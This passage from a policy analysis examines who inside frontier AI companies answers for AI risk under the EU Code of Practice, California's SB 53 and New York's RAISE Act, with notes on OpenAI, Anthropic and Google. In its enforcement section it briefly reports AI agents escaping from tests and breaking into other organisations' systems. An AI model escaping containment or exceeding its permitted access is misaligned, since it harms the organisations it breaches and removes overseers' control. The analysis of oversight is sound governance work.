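| Institutional review boards | The institution must supply enough staff | To the institution, with serious problems reported to the government | Can refuse a study | Must see the research plan | No special protection in 45 CFR 46.112 |
| Meta's Oversight Board | A trust funded by Meta | Separate from Meta's management | Binding on posts, advisory on policy | Relies partly on what Meta supplies | No removal over content decisions |
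| Data protection officer | The employer must supply them | Highest level of management | Advice only | A right to early involvement | No dismissal for doing the job |

A board with more power doesn't always get more information. Axon's board members had what they called "an unparalleled view" of products that police suppliers were considering, while the Oversight Board usually rules on posts that people have already seen. A company can safely show its plans to advisers who can only object, but it has more reason to hide them from a board that could block them. Institutional review boards largely avoid this problem because a study can't begin until the researchers have explained it to the board's satisfaction. A board with a veto over AI models would need the same arrangement, so that a company could not launch a model until it had shared its test results.

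## Legal duties on who answers for AI risk

Federal law gives American review boards the power to refuse a study. The EU, California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI, but none of these laws gives anyone inside a company a comparable power over a model. They mostly set out what developers must write down, publish and report to officials. The EU has also published detailed guidance on who in a company should be responsible for risk.

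Article 55 of the EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce the "systemic risks" they pose, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Systemic risks are risks of very large-scale harm, for example from a cyberattack or from people losing control of a model. The article doesn't specify who inside the company must do this work. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, is much more specific.

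### Four responsibilities

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities, which form the core of its Commitment 8.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, or an independent council or board |
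| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the owners, and assessing risks | At least one executive who doesn't run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the whole system is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

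Ownership, monitoring and assurance correspond to a bank's three lines, with the board above them. The strictest condition, in Measure 8.1, applies to the executive who monitors risk. That person "must not also be responsible" for the core business that may produce the risk, such as research and product development. The Code gives a chief risk officer and a vice-president for the company's safety framework as examples of suitable people.

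This does not legally bar a developer from combining the two jobs. A developer can decline to sign the Code and show another way that it complies with the Act. A developer that signs must assign all four responsibilities, but in a way that suits its own structure. If it follows the arrangement in the table, it is presumed to have met Measure 8.1. Otherwise it would have to persuade the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that regulates these models, that its arrangement is good enough. Even full adherence to the Code doesn't conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

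The presumption could still help safety staff. It gives the company's lawyers a reason to object if a chief executive proposes to make the head of research responsible for monitoring risk, even if no executive patron objects.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains Commitment 8. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the first signatories. The Act still applies to the models all these companies sell in the EU, but Meta has made no promise about who will monitor its risks.

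### Whether OpenAI's merger conflicts with the Code

OpenAI had already signed the Code when it put research and safety under one vice-president, Mia Glaese, in July 2026. Her job fits the Code's description of a risk owner well, because owners are supposed to run the activities that create the risk. A conflict would arise only if she were also the executive who monitors that risk.

Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, is the most obvious alternative, since she isn't known to run research or a product. She reports to Glaese, but Measure 8.1 restricts the monitoring executive's responsibilities and doesn't mention that person's boss. The American standards for large national banks had no such loophole.

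The AI Office could still object to Jain. Signatories agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, and the Code lists "sufficient independence" for staff who assess risk as one sign of a healthy risk culture. Jain may also be too junior, because the monitoring executive should belong to the group that sets the company's strategy and runs it day to day, and she is two levels below the chief research officer.

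OpenAI could instead choose its chief compliance officer or general counsel, neither of whom would normally run research. But monitoring includes conducting risk assessments, and the people who can test a model's hacking skills work under Glaese. A compliance officer could check whether the testers followed the procedure but would struggle to dispute their results.

So the merger doesn't breach the Code by itself, and OpenAI may have a suitable monitor. OpenAI's public framework doesn't name one, but that document is only a summary. Signatories must give the AI Office their unredacted framework, including how they have allocated responsibilities, within five business days of approving it. The office can therefore check arrangements that aren't public.

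### The Irish board and the head of Preparedness

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, is clearer about oversight, which it assigns for EU purposes to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that legally provides OpenAI's models in the EU. The subsidiary's directors have a strong reason to question a European launch, because their company would answer for it. They are in a weaker position to oversee training in the United States. A parent company can normally replace its subsidiary's directors, and the framework doesn't require any of them to be independent of OpenAI's management.

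Material changes to the framework also go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. That committee can halt a release, so it would be a more convincing overseer than the Irish board.

The framework also lists who may propose changes to it: the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. By August it was unclear whether OpenAI still had a head of Preparedness.

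An empty post would make little formal difference, since everyone else on the list could propose the same change. The right to propose changes was always weak, because OpenAI's legal department runs the update process and the framework doesn't require the department to respond. But OpenAI would lose the one official on the list whose main job was to prepare for catastrophic risks, and the others might not notice the same gaps or have time to press for a change.

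The clause would be more useful if it required OpenAI to fill the post by a deadline and tell the Safety and Security Committee when it was vacant. Someone would still have to enforce these requirements, as the long vacancy at Silicon Valley Bank showed.

### Who monitors risk at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is its closest known equivalent to a monitoring executive. The first two officers' technical jobs would have been a problem under Measure 8.1, but Anthropic created the position under its voluntary policy. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) says the company uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. The officer therefore need not be the person who monitors risk for EU purposes.

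Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers internal governance in one paragraph. It states that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", but doesn't identify any office that holds them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, has separate parts on responsibilities, resources and risk culture. Google may have given the AI Office more detail privately.

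Moving responsibility staff from DeepMind to global affairs could make it easier for Google to satisfy Measure 8.1, because global affairs doesn't build models, but those staff could lose access to information. OpenAI's merger could improve access but make the measure harder to satisfy. Under the Code, a company should provide both independence and access. It could do that by letting safety staff work beside the model builders while a separate executive decides the safety staff's pay and promotions.

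### Money, culture and retaliation

Measure 8.2 requires a company's directors and top executives to oversee whether the people responsible for systemic risk get appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. This would at least have given OpenAI's board a reason to ask how much computing power the Superalignment team was receiving. But the measure doesn't specify what amounts are appropriate, and it covers people who manage risks from the company's models, so long-range research on systems that don't exist yet might not qualify.

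Measure 8.3 commits signatories to a "healthy risk culture". Its examples include leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns, and yearly reminders of the whistleblower policy. Companies also shouldn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe, which is another of the measure's examples. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, legal action and bad performance reviews.

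These are indicators of a good culture, not separate duties, so one bad survey wouldn't prove a breach. The example on retaliation concerns "competent authorities", which would not normally include an independent evaluator such as METR, so it would do little for someone in Tomek Korbak's position. The EU's separate whistleblower directive has more legal force, but someone who works in San Francisco may find it hard to use.

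Commitment 8 does not require board approval to dismiss the executive who monitors risk, although British and Swiss banks need such approval.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Catastrophic risks are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

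That turns a company's promise into something closer to formal authority, because a safety researcher can point out that a launch that breaks the framework would also break the law. Anthropic supported the Act and argued that it would prevent developers from abandoning their commitments "quietly". A company can still abandon a commitment publicly by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

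Anthropic and OpenAI have also each separated their legal framework from their voluntary one. Anthropic's promise to pause was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary, so dropping the promise in February 2026 didn't change its compliance framework. OpenAI's detailed rules on who decides about a release are in its voluntary Preparedness Framework. Its legal framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, refers readers to those rules, but it is unclear whether that makes them enforceable. Keeping two documents lets a company experiment with ambitious rules without risking a fine for each mistake, but its most demanding promises may have less legal force than its others.

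California's law doesn't make a particular executive responsible for AI risk. A company's framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows the framework, but the company chooses those practices, so one person could run both research and safety without breaking the law.

The Act's whistleblower rules are more specific about people. They protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Those employees may report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe it. They may report to:

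- the state attorney general
- federal authorities
- a manager with authority over them
- a colleague who does similar risk work and has authority to investigate or correct the problem.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and inform officers and directors about reports at least every quarter. This gives a safety team a route to the board that doesn't depend on its boss. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

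The new protections don't cover contractors, most engineers who build models, or disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, though California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected breaches of the law. Korbak and his two colleagues might count as risk staff, but they would need to show that OpenAI had punished them for a protected report.

A legal right also helps only if people trust it enough to use it. Anthropic says its staff have an emergency alert system, a general forum for safety concerns and an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing at AI companies, argues that publishing a whistleblowing policy is only a first step. It recommends tracking how many people report concerns, how many do so anonymously and how many suffer retaliation. A high share of anonymous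 reports could mean that staff are afraid to give their names.

New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, though a company could still have designated its head of research. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's.

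### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to fix problems and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $10 billion in turnover, that would be $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

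The Commission has few people to use those powers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. The AI Office also has a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers, which could help a small staff decide what to investigate.

The first cases concern AI agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 and broke into other organisations' systems. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post. Under the Code, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI may still have met that deadline, since the post could have appeared before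 the five days were up.

Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the office's requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. None of these topics directly concerns who holds which job, though questions about outside evaluation could involve the access that evaluators such as METR receive.

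Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies to its requests (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat them as failures to assess risk during internal research. The Code supports a broad reading of the Act, since signatories agreed to manage risk throughout a model's life, including before its release. But the Code is voluntary and can't extend the Act. If the narrower reading prevails, the EU's rules will give safety staff much more legal backing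 around a launch than during training, when several of the worst incidents of 2026 occurred.

### What the laws leave to executives

| Channel | What the laws and the Code secure | What executives keep |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Under the Code, oversight of staff, money and computing power for risk work | Control of the amounts |
| Reporting line | Under the Code, a presumption that favours a monitor outside research and products | The choice of the monitor and the monitor's boss |
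| Say over release | A duty to follow the company's own framework | Most of the power to write the framework and judge whether a model meets it |
| Access to information | Reports to regulators; under the Code, information for risk staff | Control over much of what staff see day to day |
| Protection from dismissal | Protection for some reports, mainly to authorities and managers | The power to dismiss staff for other reasons |

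The laws help most with access to information. Before releasing a model, signatories of the Code must write a report explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable and how they decided to proceed. The report must also cover changes that affect safety, such as the model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to follow. The AI Office normally receives the report by launch, so it may learn that executives overruled their safety staff even if the public does not.

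The laws do much less to strengthen a safety team's say over releases, because executives still decide whether the risk is acceptable. They also don't protect safety staff from reorganisations. A company could abolish a safety team, publish an updated framework and give the team's duties to someone else. The EU's AI Office could then ask whether the new arrangement was adequate, while in California the company would mainly have to show that it was following the new framework.
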